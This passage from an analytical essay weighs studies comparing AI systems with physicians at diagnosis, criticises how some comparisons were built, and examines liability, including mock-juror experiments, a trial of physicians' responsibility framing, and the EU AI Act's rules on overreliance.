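The AI's lead was largest when patients first arrived and the least information was available. But the two physicians were internists working from the record, and the emergency doctors who had seen the patients did not take part. Brodeur and colleagues also point out that emergency care depends less on naming the disease than on deciding how urgent the case is and where the patient should go. They had called the 2024 preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, and dropped "Superhuman" from the title for the journal. Narang interviewed one of the researchers for *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large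 Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* and likewise warns against reading the results as proof that AI is ready to practise.

The AI also scored higher than physicians in all eight studies listed in the table published with *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), the Doctorina system beat each of eight primary care physicians on the leading diagnosis by 7 to 47 percentage points, though each comparison covered about 30 cases. Most of the eight studies in the table used written cases or actors. In three of them, the physicians had to consult by text chat, which few doctors are used to.

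Some of the comparisons that Emanuel and colleagues cite also favor the AI more than they appear to. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports one in which OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases, against 15.9% for internists on 302 of them. The 15.9% appears to be the score of McDuff and colleagues' physicians before they could look anything up, and they did much better with a search engine. In another comparison, physicians tested against a Microsoft system could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The AI would very likely still have done better in a fairer comparison, but by a smaller margin.

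epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. They also dismiss a review of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is reasonable, but they still rely on the 2024 trial of GPT-4, which is just as out of date. Two of the four have a commercial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

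Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book on AI in medicine, accepts that AI will often outperform doctors once someone has gathered the facts. But he doubted that AI could yet get those facts from patients, and cited Bean and colleagues' experiment with members of the public. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who object that the participants in that experiment were describing someone else's illness. They argue that a person having the worst headache of their life would have told the chatbot so, whereas one participant mentioned only a bad headache.

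This is a fair criticism of the experiment, but it doesn't fully answer Wachter, because real patients also leave out symptoms they don't know are important. Emanuel and Baker-Butler have better evidence in a study of 461 real visits, in which an AI interviewed patients by chat and then recommended treatment. Its recommendations were better than the physicians'. The physicians had access to the AI's recommendations but may not have read them, and better recommendations don't necessarily make patients healthier. Ranji emphasizes that last point in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, citing Agweyu and colleagues' trial in Kenya, where AI improved the records but did not clearly improve outcomes.

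The strongest evidence from real patients for relying on AI may come from a narrow task, adjusting insulin doses. In a 2023 randomized trial described by Medical Economics, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 for patients under ordinary care. Insulin dosing suits delegation unusually well because blood sugar readings soon show whether the last dose was right, feedback that isn't available for a rare diagnosis.

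Some objections to relying on AI would remain however accurate it became. Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, two physicians, argue that weighing a patient's circumstances and answering for the result must remain human work, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). Rodman, a senior author of the Boston comparison, takes AI's abilities seriously. Their argument is about who should answer for a decision, which a higher diagnostic score does not settle. A hospital could in principle answer for its choice to delegate, but Axios reports that who is liable for an AI's errors and who pays for its care remain largely open questions.

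### Who takes the blame

The acceptance rule covers harm to the patient, but a physician also has to consider the risk of being sued. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked mock jurors to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, the two samples had 652 and 682 jurors, randomly divided among five versions of each case.

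*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had flagged, and 78.7% did when the radiologist missed a cancer that the AI had flagged. Only half sided with the patient when the AI had missed the bleed too, although the radiologist had made the same mistake, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

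A radiologist who knew that jurors may punish ignoring an AI's flag would have a reason to act on a flag even when it is probably false, since an unnecessary scan seldom leads to court. Bernstein calls this a risk of "defensive medicine", and it would look like overreliance. The same legal pressure gives radiologists no reason to trust the AI when it finds nothing.

When the doctor and the AI had both missed the bleed, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell from half to a third once jurors knew what proportion of the AI's all-clear results were wrong. A hospital that kept the records described above would already have this figure.

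The order of reading also matters to jurors. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk* (*Nature Health*, March 2026), 282 people judged another case in which a radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had caught. Jurors held the radiologist less responsible for the miss if the radiologist had read the scan alone first and then again with the AI, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. So the independent first answer that a hospital needs for its records might also protect its radiologists, if they have time for two readings. This evidence all comes from invented cases, and there are few real precedents.

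In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians when AI products harm patients. A law that protected physicians who followed incorrect AI advice, but not those who overruled correct advice, would add to the pressure to accept the AI's advice.

Telling physicians who is responsible for an AI-assisted diagnosis can affect their accuracy, at least on vignettes. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu randomly assigned 96 Chinese physicians to four groups of 24. Each physician diagnosed ten vignettes, saw GPT-5.2's answers and could then revise their own.

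| What physicians were told about responsibility | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Responsibility is shared equally with the AI's developers | 49.6% |
| A reminder of responsibility when they disagreed with the AI | 71.7% |

The reminder added 12.5 percentage points compared with saying nothing (95% interval 4.3 to 20.7). Full responsibility made no detectable difference, which is some evidence against the idea that holding physicians fully liable will make them careful. The apparent harm from equal responsibility could be due to chance.

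Both the equal-responsibility group and the reminder group agreed with the AI more and changed their answers more than physicians who were told nothing. Since the reminder group ended up well ahead of the equal-responsibility group, the reminder may have helped physicians choose which answers to change, rather than only leading them to change more. This is a guess, because Liu and Wu give no score for GPT-5.2 alone. The reminder may also have worked because it made physicians stop and look again.

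Their second result is harder to believe. They report that the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell to 0.04 in the reminder group, on a scale from 0 to 1. If they measured the gap case by case, physicians must have had almost full confidence when right and almost none when wrong. If they first averaged confidence and accuracy over each physician's ten cases, chance alone should have produced a gap of around 0.1.

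Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names overreliance as a risk, but not the opposite error of rejecting a correct answer. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the system does well, stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, and disregard or reverse that output. A hospital could teach its staff to be suspicious of every recommendation, lose most of the benefit, and still meet the duty as written. The Act set this duty to begin in August 2027 for AI in medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028.
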